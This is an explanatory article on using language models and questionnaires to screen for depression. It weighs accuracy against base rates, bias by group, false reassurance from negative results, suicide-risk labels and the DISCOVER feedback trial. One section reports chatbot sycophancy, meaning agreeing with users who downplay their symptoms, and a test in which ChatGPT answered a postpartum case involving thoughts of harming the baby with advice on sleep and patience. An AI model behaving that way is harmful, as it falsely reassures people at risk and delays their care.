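The text the models processed came from a different conversation, which avoids criterion contamination. Interviewers asked people to describe the previous day, then a very positive event, a very negative one, a time they felt accepted and a time they felt rejected. The interviewers didn't ask about symptoms. Five models received each transcript and were instructed to explain in two or three sentences whether the person showed signs of depression, then answer yes or no. The models had no examples to learn from and couldn't ask follow-up questions.

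The best of them, GPT-4.1 Mini, was right about depression 86% of the time. That sounds respectable until one notices that 474 of the 555 people didn't have depression. A program that answered "no" for everyone would be right 474 times, or 85% of the time. The other conditions in the study give similar comparisons:

| Condition | People who had it | Best model's accuracy | Same answer for everyone |
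|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 81 | 86% | 85% |
| PTSD | 125 | 81% | 77% |
| Anxiety disorder | 150 | 72% | 73% |
| Any current disorder | 286 | 65% | 52% |

The other four models scored between 77% and 85% on depression, so none of them beat the program that always answers "no".

GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 23 of the 81 depressed people in Zhu and colleagues' study, a sensitivity of about 28%. The paper's text and tables give accuracy for depression but not sensitivity, so these figures are inferred from word counts. Zhu and colleagues counted certain kinds of words in the model's explanations and reported the averages separately for the depressed people it flagged and the ones it missed. Word counts are whole numbers, and only a split of 23 flagged and 58 missed produces all six averages.

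A cruder check supports this. The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how well yes-or-no answers match the truth, with 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect match. It never exceeded 0.38 in this study, so at 86% accuracy, sensitivity could be at most about 42%.

The model flagged 23 of the 81 depressed people and got 86% of all answers right, so it must have wrongly flagged about 20 of the 474 others, a specificity of around 96%. In the same group, a PHQ-9 with a sensitivity and specificity of 85% would find about 69 of the depressed people and wrongly flag about 71 others. Its accuracy would be 85%, the same as answering "no" every time, so accuracy alone can't distinguish a useful screener from one that never flags anybody.

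The 28% can't fairly be applied to every chatbot, because these models could not ask about sleep or mood. A clinician limited to the same transcripts might also miss many people. The result is most relevant to passive screening, where software can use only what a person happened to say.

### Coping, support and missed cases

To understand why the models missed people, Zhu and colleagues also searched GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations for words about symptoms, impaired functioning, and what they call protective context, which includes coping strategies, supportive friends and keeping up with responsibilities. They report that in missed cases of anxiety and PTSD, the explanations often mentioned symptoms together with signs of coping or support. They interpret this to mean that the model detected the symptoms but gave them less weight because the person seemed to be managing.

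The detailed results support this less firmly than the summary suggests. For anxiety, explanations contained an average of 1.28 protective terms for people the model missed and 0.74 for those it flagged. For PTSD, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. For depression, it was as large as for anxiety, but with fewer cases it wasn't statistically significant. Explanations for missed cases of depression did contain clearly fewer words about impaired functioning, an average of 0.16 against 0.57 for flagged cases.

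These findings describe the model's written explanations, which Zhu and colleagues caution may not reflect how it reached its answers. The word counts may also include symptoms that the model listed as absent. In one sample explanation in the paper, the model answers "no" and says the person did not report low mood, anhedonia (loss of pleasure) or hopelessness, but a keyword search that ignores negation would count three symptoms. The paper mentions no correction for this, and such miscounting might explain why the missed cases of anxiety and PTSD seem to contain even more symptom language than the detected ones.

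A system can reasonably take coping into account. In the same data, people whose explanations contained more protective language were less likely to have depression according to the SCID. But a system that treats coping as proof of health may miss depressed people who still go to work, see friends and talk warmly about both.

### Do stronger models do better?

The models in this benchmark were LLaMA 3, DeepSeek, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini. The three OpenAI models are small, cheap versions, and much stronger models now exist.

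Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dep-LLM*, tested several newer ones on DAIC-WOZ, a widely used set of interviews in which an animated character, controlled by a hidden person, talks to volunteers. The published scores imply a test group of 47 people, 14 of whom counted as depressed. They also make it possible to work out how each model erred:

| Model | Depressed people flagged (of 14) | Others wrongly flagged (of 33) | Accuracy |
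|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 12 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 7 | 79% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10 | 9 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 9 | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 8 | 70% |
| "No" for everyone | 0 | 0 | 70% |

These models found between 57% and 86% of the depressed participants, a far larger share than GPT-4.1 Mini found in the other benchmark, but they also raised many more false alarms. GPT-5.5 had the same accuracy as a program that always answers "no", although GPT-5.5 missed two of the 14 depressed participants and the program would have missed all of them.

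The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable. The DAIC-WOZ labels come from the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that participants filled in themselves, and in the interviews they often talk explicitly about their symptoms and past diagnoses. With only 14 depressed people, changing the classification of one of them moves sensitivity by seven percentage points. The newer models may well be better at detecting depression, but these results can't show how much better they are when measured against a diagnostic interview.

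Lyu and colleagues' own method reached 85%. It has a model assess family, work, mental state and medical history separately, then gives more weight to the conclusions it generated with more certainty. However, the 85% comes from the best of 21 models they tried on the same 47 people, and picking the best result in this way tends to overstate performance. On a second set of interviews, the same method and model scored 75%.

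Another weakness of DAIC-WOZ is that many systems trained on it owe their accuracy to the interviewer's prompts rather than to anything the participant says, according to Burdisso and colleagues (2024), cited by Tieleman and colleagues. An interviewer who hears about a diagnosis asks about it, so the follow-up question reveals the diagnosis.

### How much depends on the choice of model

Even on a single set of interviews, scores can depend more on the software than on the person interviewed. Lin used 880 combinations of model, prompt and scoring method to rate 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews, and measured how much each factor contributed to the variation in scores. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5%.

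Some of the difference between models comes from how readily they flag people, which a clinic would not see by comparing only their AUCs. In their typical set-ups, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked participants almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. But among 100 people, 30 of whom scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, Qwen2.5 7B would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral 7B would flag 80 and miss one.

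Trivial changes also had large effects. In some versions the models answered with letters, from A for "not at all" to D for "nearly every day". Reversing the letters changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points for the median model and by up to 85 points. One participant with a PHQ-8 score of 5, well below the cut-off, screened positive with half of the 880 combinations.

A clinic can partly correct this by giving a few dozen of its own patients a questionnaire and adjusting the software's threshold to match the results. In Lin's data, doing this with 40 people was enough to raise average accuracy from 61% to 75% and halve the disagreement between raters, to about 20% of participants. The remaining disagreement was about which people to flag, since two raters still disagreed about nearly one person in five when every rater had to select the same number of participants.

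The main findings held up in 86 new interviews from the same laboratory. But the labels again came from a self-reported questionnaire, and Lin tested only open models of up to 21 billion parameters, without letting them reason at length before answering. The larger models ranked people better, and their thresholds varied less. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so the study doesn't show whether they would have agreed with each other more than the models did. Lin mentions a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists disagreed about the same videotaped patients, a problem that structured interviews were meant to solve.

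### Sex and race

All five models in the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues were more accurate about depression in men than in women. GPT-4.1 Mini was 91% accurate for men and 82% for women, and LLaMA 3 was 89% accurate for men and 72% for women.

These figures don't show whether the models miss more depressed women, because the paper gives no sensitivity by sex and doesn't say how many of the 81 people with depression were women. If 50 of them were, a program that answered "no" for everyone would be 82% accurate for women and 89% accurate for men, close to GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy. The gap may reflect a real weakness in the models or only a higher rate of depression among the women in the sample.

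All five models were also less accurate for depression in non-white participants, by three to eight percentage points, but the same caution applies. About 78% of the sample was white, and Zhu and colleagues had to put everyone else into a single group, which could conceal larger differences within it. They found no consistent pattern by race or age across the four diagnoses, though only 40 participants were 65 or older.

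Lin's study shows that comparisons between women and men can change with the choice of model, prompt and scoring method. Women in the sample reported slightly more severe symptoms than men, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But 16% of the combinations tested showed more severe symptoms in men, and 14% produced a statistically significant gap that was absent from the participants' own answers. A researcher who used one of these combinations to study sex differences in depression could publish a false finding introduced by the software.

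The evidence of a racial difference is clearer for social media text. Tieleman and colleagues describe a 2024 study of 868 Facebook users by Rai and colleagues, *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*. A model trained on white participants' posts produced estimates that correlated with depression scores at 0.39 among other white participants and 0.13 among Black participants. Squaring these correlations shows that the model accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores among white participants and under 2% among Black participants.

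A classifier like this would be nearly useless for Black users, but that failure would barely lower its overall accuracy in a mostly white sample. It could miss depressed people whose language doesn't fit the pattern, or flag people who aren't depressed but ordinarily write that way. Developers can't tell from correlations which error is more common, so they would have to report sensitivity and specificity for each group. Tieleman and colleagues say such reporting is necessary before anyone uses these models on whole populations, though they didn't report results by race for Ash.

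### Language and culture

There is little evidence on other languages. HopeBot works in English and Mandarin, and its agreement with the self-completed form was slightly lower among participants in China (an intraclass correlation of 0.88) than in the UK (0.94). Guo and colleagues consider the difference too small to matter clinically. It's hard to conclude more from 64 participants in China and 68 in the UK, since the two groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison also can't detect a problem that affects the chatbot and the form equally, such as a question that people in one country understand differently.

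Moon and colleagues built DepressLLM from the spoken memories of 3,699 people in South Korea, each of whom described a happy experience and a painful one. When they adjusted GPT-4.1 to this material, its AUC at a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10 rose from 0.72 to about 0.84. This suggests that local examples can improve a general-purpose model considerably. However, the adjusted model had also learned the format of the task, so language and culture may account for only part of the gain.

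People also express distress differently. Two psychiatrists who reviewed DepressLLM's errors suggested that some participants had low PHQ-9 scores because of somatization, in which emotional distress shows up as physical complaints. In one case they pointed to resignation, quoting the remark "Isn't everyone like this?" Someone who considers constant exhaustion normal may not report it as a problem on a form or in a chat.

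### People who understate their symptoms

The psychiatrists' review gives some reason to think that language models could help identify depressed people whom questionnaires miss. Moon and colleagues selected 16 high-confidence DepressLLM predictions that contradicted the PHQ-9 score. Both psychiatrists agreed with the model in 12 of these cases. In ten of those 12, the model had classed the person as depressed despite a low PHQ-9 score. The psychiatrists attributed some of the low scores to underreporting or to poor awareness of one's own mood.

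This is suggestive, but the psychiatrists never met the participants. They reviewed only cases in which the model disagreed with the questionnaire, and they worked from the same narratives and the model's explanations, which may have influenced them. Even when they agreed with the model, they criticised some of its reasoning for giving too much weight to childhood hardship or to grief for a dead son and too little to the person's current mood. In the other four cases, the two psychiatrists disagreed with each other.

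A model can only detect distress that appears in the text. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), a study of people at high risk of schizophrenia, found that a model tended to score symptoms too low when people hadn't explicitly mentioned them in open-ended interviews, especially mood symptoms and psychotic symptoms such as hallucinations. The model usually did better when interviewers asked about symptoms systematically.

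A single instruction from developers can change how many people a model flags. When Lin told models to rate only symptoms that participants explicitly reported and to treat the rest as absent, the share of participants flagged fell by a median of 27 percentage points. The instruction is sensible if the aim is to stop models from inventing symptoms, but it also means that a person who avoids talking about a symptom is rated as not having it.

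Quiet people may be missed for the same reason. In Lin's data, participants who talked more were flagged more often than their PHQ-8 scores would predict. Slowness, fatigue and trouble concentrating are symptoms of depression that can make a person say less. Among participants who scored below the cut-off for depression, those with more PTSD symptoms were flagged more often, so the models were probably detecting some distress other than depression.

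Some people find software easier to confide in. HopeBot's users gave it an average of 8.4 out of 10 for letting them express feelings without judgement, and many mentioned anonymity. Others said they were uncomfortable telling an AI system such private things. The study doesn't show whether anyone disclosed symptoms to the chatbot that they would have hidden from a doctor.

People who hide their symptoms from both the questionnaire and the chatbot don't appear as errors in most of this research. If someone answers "not at all" to every PHQ-9 question and then chats cheerfully about work, the chatbot's negative result counts as correct in a study that uses the PHQ-9 as its label. A skilled interviewer might notice hesitation and ask again, though people can mislead interviewers too.

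## Does a negative result falsely reassure people at risk?

In the earlier example of 10,000 chatbot users, 150 had depression but got a negative result. False reassurance occurs when someone believes they are well or need no help because of a wrong negative result. It harms them only if they then put off seeking help they would otherwise have sought, and the delay leaves them worse off.

Screeners wrongly clear some people who have depression. Whether this delays care depends on what those people would have done without the test. A negative result doesn't delay someone who was never going to see a doctor, although the tool has missed a chance to help them. If a screener misses 150 users, 40% of whom would otherwise have sought help within three months, and a negative result lowers this to 30%, then 15 of them would delay seeking help because of the result. Both percentages are invented,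 and there is little evidence for estimating the real ones.

### Evidence from other kinds of screening

Most of the research on false reassurance concerns physical illness. Petticrew, Sowden and Lister-Sharp (2001), in *False-Negative Results in Screening Programs*, reviewed national screening programmes, where tests missed from 1% of cases in some screening of newborn babies to more than 30% in some studies of cervical screening. The PHQ-9's 15% falls within this range. Many of the papers Petticrew and colleagues read described false reassurance as a likely result of missed cases, but few had measured it. They give a reason to expect it, which is that people often come to screening to hear that they are well, whereas doctors screen them to find disease.

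A later review, *Do negative screening test results cause false reassurance?* (Cooper, Harvie and French, 2017), found nine trials that compared people who had received a negative result with people who hadn't been screened. The trials measured how likely people thought they were to get the disease, how much they worried, how they rated their health, and whether they smoked, drank, exercised or ate differently. The differences were mostly small, and few were statistically significant. Cooper and colleagues conclude that false reassurance should not count as a significant harm of screening, though they rate the risk of bias in the evidence as high.

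This offers only limited reassurance about depression, because none of those outcomes is a delay in seeking help. Also, nearly everyone with a negative result is well, so a group average can hide a large effect on the few who aren't. In the chatbot example, if a negative result cut help-seeking by 10 percentage points among the 2% who are depressed and had no effect on anyone else, help-seeking across the whole group would fall by only 0.2 points.

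The evidence on delay comes mainly from breast cancer, and it is mixed. Petticrew and colleagues describe a study of women whose breast cancers could already be felt. If a negative mammogram had delayed the biopsy, the woman was more likely to have cancer in her lymph nodes by the time of surgery. A British study found no difference in prognosis after a false negative. In a Canadian screening study, errors delayed the diagnosis of 35% of the cancers that appeared between screening rounds, by one to 11 months. That figure measures delay caused by errors, not whether the women felt reassured. In the biopsy study, the mammogram may well have reassured the doctor rather than the patient.

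Interviews give a better idea of how reassurance might work. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’*, a systematic review, covers people who went to a doctor with possible cancer symptoms and got an all-clear. Some put new symptoms down to the original harmless diagnosis, in some cases years later. Others felt so poorly supported that they didn't want to go back. In *Unintended consequences of an ‘all-clear’ diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms*, some patients thought they should ignore their symptoms, even as these got worse, because they trusted the test or the doctor. Many worried about looking like hypochondriacs.

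These patients had symptoms when they asked for help, as do many people who ask a chatbot whether they are depressed, so they resemble those chatbot users more closely than healthy people who attend routine screening do. But interviews can't show how often reassurance causes delay. For example, *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* (Barnett, Weller and colleagues, 2018) describes interviews with 26 people whose bowel cancer was diagnosed after a negative test, but has no comparison group of people with the same cancer who weren't tested.

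People also tend to think that others are more easily reassured than they are themselves. This view was common in the focus groups described in *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result and potential impact on future*. Participants accepted that a negative result might delay a visit to the doctor for a while, but didn't think it would stop them from going if symptoms persisted.

### Is depression different?

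In some ways, false reassurance should do less harm in depression. Unlike someone with early bowel cancer, who may feel nothing, a depressed person feels low every day and may not believe a result that contradicts this. Some episodes of depression also lift without treatment. A false negative may even spare a person anxiety if treatment wouldn't have helped them, according to a table of consequences that Petticrew and colleagues reproduce.

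In other ways, a negative result could do more to deter people with depression from seeing a doctor. Hopelessness, tiredness and a sense of worthlessness already make it hard to ask for help. Someone who suspects they are just lazy or weak may take a negative result as confirmation. The fear of wasting a doctor's time, which kept some of the cancer patients away, is probably at least as strong in people who feel worthless. These effects are plausible, but none of the studies above tested them in people with depression.

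The harm from delay also varies greatly between conditions. In phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that newborn screening detects, a missed case can lead to severe and permanent disability. A missed case of depression means, at the least, more weeks or months of symptoms that treatment might have relieved. Any further harm depends on the person and on whether good treatment was available.

### The "low risk" label

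Psychiatrists have a similar argument about suicide. Many services sort patients into low, medium and high risk, and critics say the "low" label falsely reassures staff. NHS England's 2025 guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, calls this the "low-risk paradox". About 17 people die by suicide in the UK every day. Five are in contact with mental health services, and staff had assessed four of those five as at low or no risk at their last contact. *Suicide risk assessment in a large public mental health service* found that, among 68 people in Australia who died within 31 days of contact with a service, staff had classified 75% as low risk and nobody as high risk.

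These numbers cover only people who died. We can't tell whether the low-risk label carried any information without also knowing what share of all patients received it. If staff call 80% of patients low risk and the label is unrelated to who dies, about 80% of deaths will be in the low-risk group. But if they call 95% of patients low risk and 80% of deaths are in that group, the remaining patients are nearly five times as likely to die.

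*Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 37 studies that followed psychiatric patients rated as high risk and those who were not. Over about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. The ratings separated people to some extent, but 44% of the patients who died had not been in the high-risk group. If a service rated 800 of 1,000 patients as low risk and 200 as high risk, these rates would mean about seven deaths in the low-risk group and 11 in the high-risk group.

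A "low risk" label also goes out of date quickly. NHS England warns that suicidal impulses can shift within minutes, and Teismann and colleagues cite studies in which 11% to 17% of people said they had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan before their attempt. An assessment also depends on what people are willing to say, and Teismann and colleagues cite research suggesting that 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour tell no one about it.

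Teismann and colleagues say that staff typically do little for patients they have classified as low risk, who may miss out on treatment or get hardly any follow-up after leaving hospital. This could make the label itself harmful, but they cite no study comparing similar patients with and without it. Hawton, Lascelles and colleagues likewise argue in *Assessment of suicide risk in mental health practice* (2022) that a preoccupation with prediction can harm both patient care and clinicians.

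NICE, the body that sets clinical standards in England, tells staff in its self-harm guideline not to use risk scales, or categories of low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. NHS England calls the continued use of such categories unacceptable and tells practitioners not to take a denial of suicidal thoughts at face value. It wants them to work out with each person what makes that person more or less safe, and to write a plan together. In *Risk is dead. Long live risk*, Huber, Greiner and colleagues (2025) support the change but think it doesn't go far enough. The guidance still calls for a "risk formulation", and they worry that this phrase will bring prediction back.

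These rules concern predicting suicide, so they don't rule out using the PHQ-9 to screen for current depression. But a chatbot that turned "not at all" on item 9 into "low suicide risk" would be using a single answer to produce the kind of label that NHS England rejects.

### Someone still has to decide who comes first

Services can't offer every treatment to everyone. *Embedding an Evidence-Based Model for Suicide Prevention in the National Health Service* describes a service that gave its main treatment for acute suicidality to fewer than 2% of cases. Offering it to everyone with suicidal thoughts would have overwhelmed the staff.

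A "low" risk rating can reflect a shortage of local services as well as the patient's risk. In *Beliefs about and approaches to youth suicide risk screening and triage*, US clinicians said they were uncomfortable rating a young patient as moderate risk because there was often no suitable service available soon enough. Many felt they had to rate such patients as low or high risk instead.

Fazel, Runeson and colleagues, in *Risks and benefits of probabilistic suicide risk tools*, make the most detailed case for continuing to use risk prediction tools. They built OxSATS, which uses 11 facts about a person treated for self-harm to estimate the chance of suicide over the next two years. It gives a probability with no fixed cut-off, and they expect clinicians to overrule it when they have relevant information that it doesn't use. Clinicians' unaided judgement may be less accurate than the tool.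 In the only study Fazel and colleagues know of that tested such judgement after self-harm, clinicians' ratings had an AUC of 0.54 over 12 months, barely better than guessing. OxSATS had an AUC of about 0.76. At the main cut-off used in its validation study, its sensitivity was 82%, so nearly one in five of the people who died by suicide would have scored below it.

Teismann and colleagues would prioritize people by their needs and the severity of their current suicidal thoughts. They compare this to chest pain, which doctors treat as urgent without first calculating who will die. When a service on Australia's Gold Coast replaced risk categories with a similar approach, the number of people coming back after a suicide attempt fell by 35%, although other changes may have contributed. Teismann and colleagues admit that using severity doesn't fully solve the problem either, since some people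 who die will have seemed less severely ill.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Fazel and colleagues say that nobody should use OxSATS to justify withdrawing treatment, and Teismann and colleagues accept that some people need more care than others. Using a high score to move someone up a queue is much easier to defend than using a low score to turn someone away. It seems sensible to apply the same distinction to depression chatbots.

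### Reassurance in conversation

Unlike a paper questionnaire, a chatbot can reinforce a person's belief that their symptoms aren't serious. Suppose someone writes that they have barely slept for a month but are probably just stressed. A good interviewer would ask what else had changed, but a chatbot may agree that stress is the likely cause and suggest a regular bedtime.

Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, meaning that a model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. Anthony Becker, a US military psychiatrist, described it to advisers of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as one of two major weaknesses, according to the FDA's meeting summary, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). The other was that models are poor at detecting their own errors and can express high confidence in a wrong answer. Together, these weaknesses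 are a problem when a person plays down their symptoms, because the chatbot may repeat the person's explanation as if it were an independent opinion.

A chatbot can falsely reassure people at risk without giving a formal result. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* describes a test in which researchers gave ChatGPT the case of a woman who had recently given birth and had insomnia, mood changes, risk factors for suicide and thoughts of harming her baby. ChatGPT recommended social and psychological support and a "safety assessment", but it also advised better sleep habits and patience with the recovery, and never mentioned postpartum depression or psychosis. The guide doesn't specify which version the researchers used, and current models may do better. Because ChatGPT gave no score or verdict, a study that counted only formal negative results would not record this as a miss.

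Some evidence suggests that people might believe such reassurance. Most of the HopeBot users who compared their two results trusted the chatbot's more than the form's. The guide cites a survey in which 92.7% of young Americans who had used generative AI for mental health advice found it helpful, and warns that patients may mistake a chatbot's output for professional advice. But this evidence doesn't show that people would believe a chatbot over their own experience. Researchers could test that by randomly assigning people with low mood to a chatbot that asks follow-up questions or one that accepts their explanations, then asking them how likely they think it is that they are depressed.

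If an app advertises that it scans text in the background for signs of depression, a user who never gets an alert may conclude that there are none. A parent or clinician who expects alerts could make the same mistake. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the absence of a flag from GPT-4.1 Mini lowered the probability that a person had depression only from 14.6% to about 11%. Anyone who relies on such a system needs to know that the lack of an alert is only weak evidence that someone isn't depressed.

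### A trial that could measure the harm

DISCOVER, the main trial of automated feedback after online depression screening, can't show whether a negative result falsely reassures people at risk. According to *Automated Feedback After Internet-Based Depression Screening*, the researchers randomised only people who had screened positive, so no participant could have received a false negative.

An Australian trial that recruited adults through Facebook came closer to testing this, because it also randomised people with low scores. Some learned that they were unlikely to have the condition they had been tested for (depression or social anxiety), and the rest got only general advice about where to find help. Three months later, the two groups of low scorers did not differ significantly in their use of professional services. But only about a third of all participants completed the follow-up, and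 the trial had no diagnostic interviews to identify low scorers who did have the condition.

A better trial would randomise people who screen negative before they see any result. One group would get a plain negative result, another a negative result with safeguards, and a third only general information about help. Researchers would measure belief, delay and harm separately by asking all participants how likely they thought they were to be depressed, recording when they first contacted a professional, and tracking their symptoms for a year.

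The difficult part of studying false reassurance is finding the people the screener missed. If clinicians interviewed everyone at the start, they would have to tell the depressed participants their diagnosis, which would undo the reassurance. They could instead hold the interviews after three months and ask about the weeks around the test, though participants would misremember some details. Anyone who reported suicidal thoughts at the start would need help immediately and couldn't take part.

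The trial would also have to be very large. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop in help-seeking from 40% to 30%, it would need about 350 depressed people per group. If 2% of people with negative results are depressed, that means about 36,000 participants across two groups. Recruiting only people with PHQ-9 scores of 5 to 9 would reduce the total to about 16,000, before allowing for dropouts. In the earlier figures for 10,000 users, that range includes 130 of the 150 depressed people the screening missed and 2,880 people who aren't depressed, so about 4% of them are depressed.

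### Wording a negative result

Even without such a trial, a developer has to tell people something. A careful message might read:

> Your answers suggest that you probably don't have depression at the moment, but about 2 in 100 people with this result do. The questions covered only the past two weeks. They did not check for past manic episodes or for physical causes of tiredness and poor sleep. See a doctor if you feel low or lose interest in things on most days for two weeks, if you are struggling to cope, or if you are still worried. If you have thoughts of ending your life, get help now, whatever your score. You can take this test again in two weeks.

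The "2 in 100" has to be adjusted for how common depression is among a service's users. If 30% of them are depressed, it would be about 7 in 100. In the cancer interviews, patients stayed away from the doctor partly because nobody had told them what to do if symptoms came back. The advice on when to see a doctor is meant to address that problem.

Some people with a negative score shouldn't be told that all is well. If someone reports any thoughts of self-harm on item 9, or is plainly distressed, the software should respond to that before it mentions the score. Reassuring them contradicts what they have just said, and may discourage them from saying it again.

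Offering a repeat test would flag more people who don't have depression. If the errors on the two tests were unrelated, the share of depressed people missed both times would fall from 15% to about 2%, but the share of people without depression who were flagged at least once would rise from 15% to 28%. In practice, the same people tend to score just above or just below the cut-off each time, so both changes would be smaller.

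Warnings also have limits. Petticrew and colleagues want everyone who is screened to be fully told what a negative result means, but they caution that stressing a test's weaknesses may put off people who would benefit from it. At the FDA meeting, a representative of Slingshot AI said Ash repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose them. Tom Maddox, one of the FDA advisers, argued that reminders alone can't overcome automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, and that regulators may have to limit what such systems do. The advisers also wanted trials of AI therapy devices to report how often the software misses safety problems.

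In *False-negative results in screening programmes* (2000), Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues called for research on how to explain the risk that remains after a negative test. Experiments on the wording of mental health feedback have mostly focused on people with symptoms. In *Impact of Mental Health Screening on Promoting Immediate Online Help-Seeking* (2018), Choi, Milne and colleagues compared humorous feedback with feedback that showed users how they scored relative to other people, and counted clicks on links to outside help. Developers could cheaply run the same kind of test on negative results, although a click on the day doesn't show whether someone will see a doctor if they feel worse two months later.

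## Does telling people they may be depressed help or harm them?

A positive result helps someone only if it leads to something useful, such as a visit to a doctor, treatment, or a better understanding of what is wrong. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from DISCOVER, the German trial of automated feedback. The feedback made little measurable difference to people's depression, but one version may have temporarily worsened suicidal thoughts.

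### The DISCOVER trial

Between January 2021 and January 2022, researchers in Hamburg recruited people across Germany through social media, a survey panel, search engines and posters. They advertised a study of stress and psychological well-being and didn't mention that they were testing depression screening. In all, 4,878 people completed the PHQ-9 online. The trial took the 1,178 adults who scored 10 or more and had had no diagnosis of depression or treatment for it in the past year, and a computer assigned them at random to three groups:

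- **No feedback (391 people).** They saw a thank-you page.
- **Standard feedback (393).** They could open a page saying that their answers indicated significant depressive symptoms. It advised them to see a health professional, linked to a service for booking an appointment within two weeks, and described depression and its treatment.
- **Tailored feedback (394).** They could open a page with the same basic information, adapted to their own symptoms, treatment preferences, health insurance and place of residence. It also asked whether they thought they were depressed and whether they were worried, and the order of the remaining text depended on their answers.

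In every group, people who reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days saw an extra page urging them to get help immediately.

The main results came out in 2024. Sikorski (2025), in *Benefits and harms of internet-based depression screening followed by automated feedback*, a doctoral thesis by a member of the team, gives these figures for the six months after screening:

| | No feedback | Standard | Tailored |
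|---|---|---|---|
| **Average fall in PHQ-9 score** | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| **New diagnosis of depression** | 13% | 16% | 17% |
| **Psychotherapy or antidepressants** | 25% | 29% | 28% |
| **Sought help from a professional** | 41% | 45% | 49% |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, but the trial can't rule out a modest effect on help-seeking. In the two feedback groups combined, 47% of people sought help, compared with 41% of those who got no feedback. The uncertainty around that difference ranges from a decrease of about 1 percentage point to an increase of about 12.

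The first row also shows why a control group matters. People who received no result still improved by 3.4 points. Some of them probably recovered naturally, and people chosen for a high score on one day tend to score lower the next time. A company that measured its users only before and after giving them a result could easily have taken credit for this improvement. Sikorski cites two earlier studies that reported uptake rates of 30% to 60% after online feedback. One of them, by Choi and colleagues, counted clicks on links to outside help and compared two styles of feedback, without a group that received no feedback. These rates are less encouraging given that 41% of the DISCOVER participants who got no feedback sought professional help.

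### Why the result changed so little

The feedback was based on a theory that people delay getting help because they don't recognise their symptoms as an illness. If someone blames months of exhaustion on work, a message about depression might change their mind. But 86% of the participants thought they were or might be depressed before they saw any result, so most of them needed something other than being told they might be depressed.

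About 95% of those offered feedback opened the page, but only about a third clicked on any of its links or information boxes. Sikorski points out that a person who reads a result at home still has to contact a doctor, which can be hard for someone who is tired or ashamed. German health insurance covers depression care, so cost was a smaller obstacle than it would be in many other countries.

Even if feedback prompted a few more people to get treatment, their improvement would barely change the group average. Taking the figures at face value, about 3.5 more people in every 100 had treatment with feedback than without it. If treatment lowered each of their scores by an extra 5 points, the average for all 100 would fall by less than 0.2 points. That improvement would matter to those few people, but a trial of this size could not detect such a small change in the average.

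In *Heterogeneity in Effects of Automated Results Feedback After Online Depression Screening*, Klee, Jaeger and colleagues (2025) found no subgroup that reliably did better or worse with feedback. They were checking whether feedback had helped some people and harmed others, so that the effects cancelled out. Using data from 946 participants, they trained a machine-learning model on half of them to predict who would benefit, then tested its predictions on the other half. There was a hint that feedback worked less well for people who believed strongly that treatment could help them, which is the opposite of what one might expect. However, the model predicted changes in depression poorly, so it could have missed real differences between people.

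*Automated Feedback After Internet-Based Depression Screening* also found that feedback made no statistically significant difference to total costs or quality of life over six months.

### The search for harms

An intervention with little benefit is worthwhile only if it does very little harm. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (2025) covers 948 of the 1,178 participants, or 80%. The researchers left out people who had no follow-up data or hadn't taken part properly, for example because they never opened the feedback. Leaving out people who never opened it is sensible when looking for harm, because feedback they didn't see couldn't have upset them.

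Two to five days after screening, trained psychology students interviewed participants by telephone using the SCID. They reached 820 of the 948 and found that 306 of these (37%) did not meet the criteria for major depression, making them false positives. The researchers counted these participants as misdiagnosed if they later reported that a professional had diagnosed depression or burnout, and as mistreated if they started psychotherapy or antidepressants.

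The other outcomes compared people's answers with their own earlier ones. Depression counted as worse if the PHQ-9 score rose by at least 4.4 points, which in practice means five. Suicidal ideation counted as worse if the answer to item 9 rose by at least one step, for example from "not at all" to "several days".

| | No feedback | Standard | Tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misdiagnosis, 6 months** | 3.5% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
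| **Mistreatment, 6 months** | 8.3% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| **Worse depression, 1 month** | 2.9% | 5.7% | 2.0% |
| **Worse depression, 6 months** | 6.8% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| **More troubled by symptoms, 1 month** | 2.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| **More troubled by symptoms, 6 months** | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| **Worse suicidal ideation, 1 month** | 6.4% | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| **Worse suicidal ideation, 6 months** | 9.4% | 10.5% | 13.1% |

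Only one comparison with the no-feedback group was statistically significant: the one between 12.3% and 6.4% for suicidal ideation at one month.

The first two rows are reassuring about feedback, but they make misdiagnosis and mistreatment look rarer than they were. The percentages are shares of everyone interviewed, including the 514 people who had major depression and so couldn't count as misdiagnosed. Across all three groups, 35 people were misdiagnosed and 64 mistreated, or about 11% and 21% of the 306 false positives. Feedback doesn't seem to have caused this, since mistreatment was slightly more common without it. "Mistreatment" may also be the wrong word in many cases, because participants had fairly high anxiety scores on average and some may have had good treatment for an anxiety disorder.

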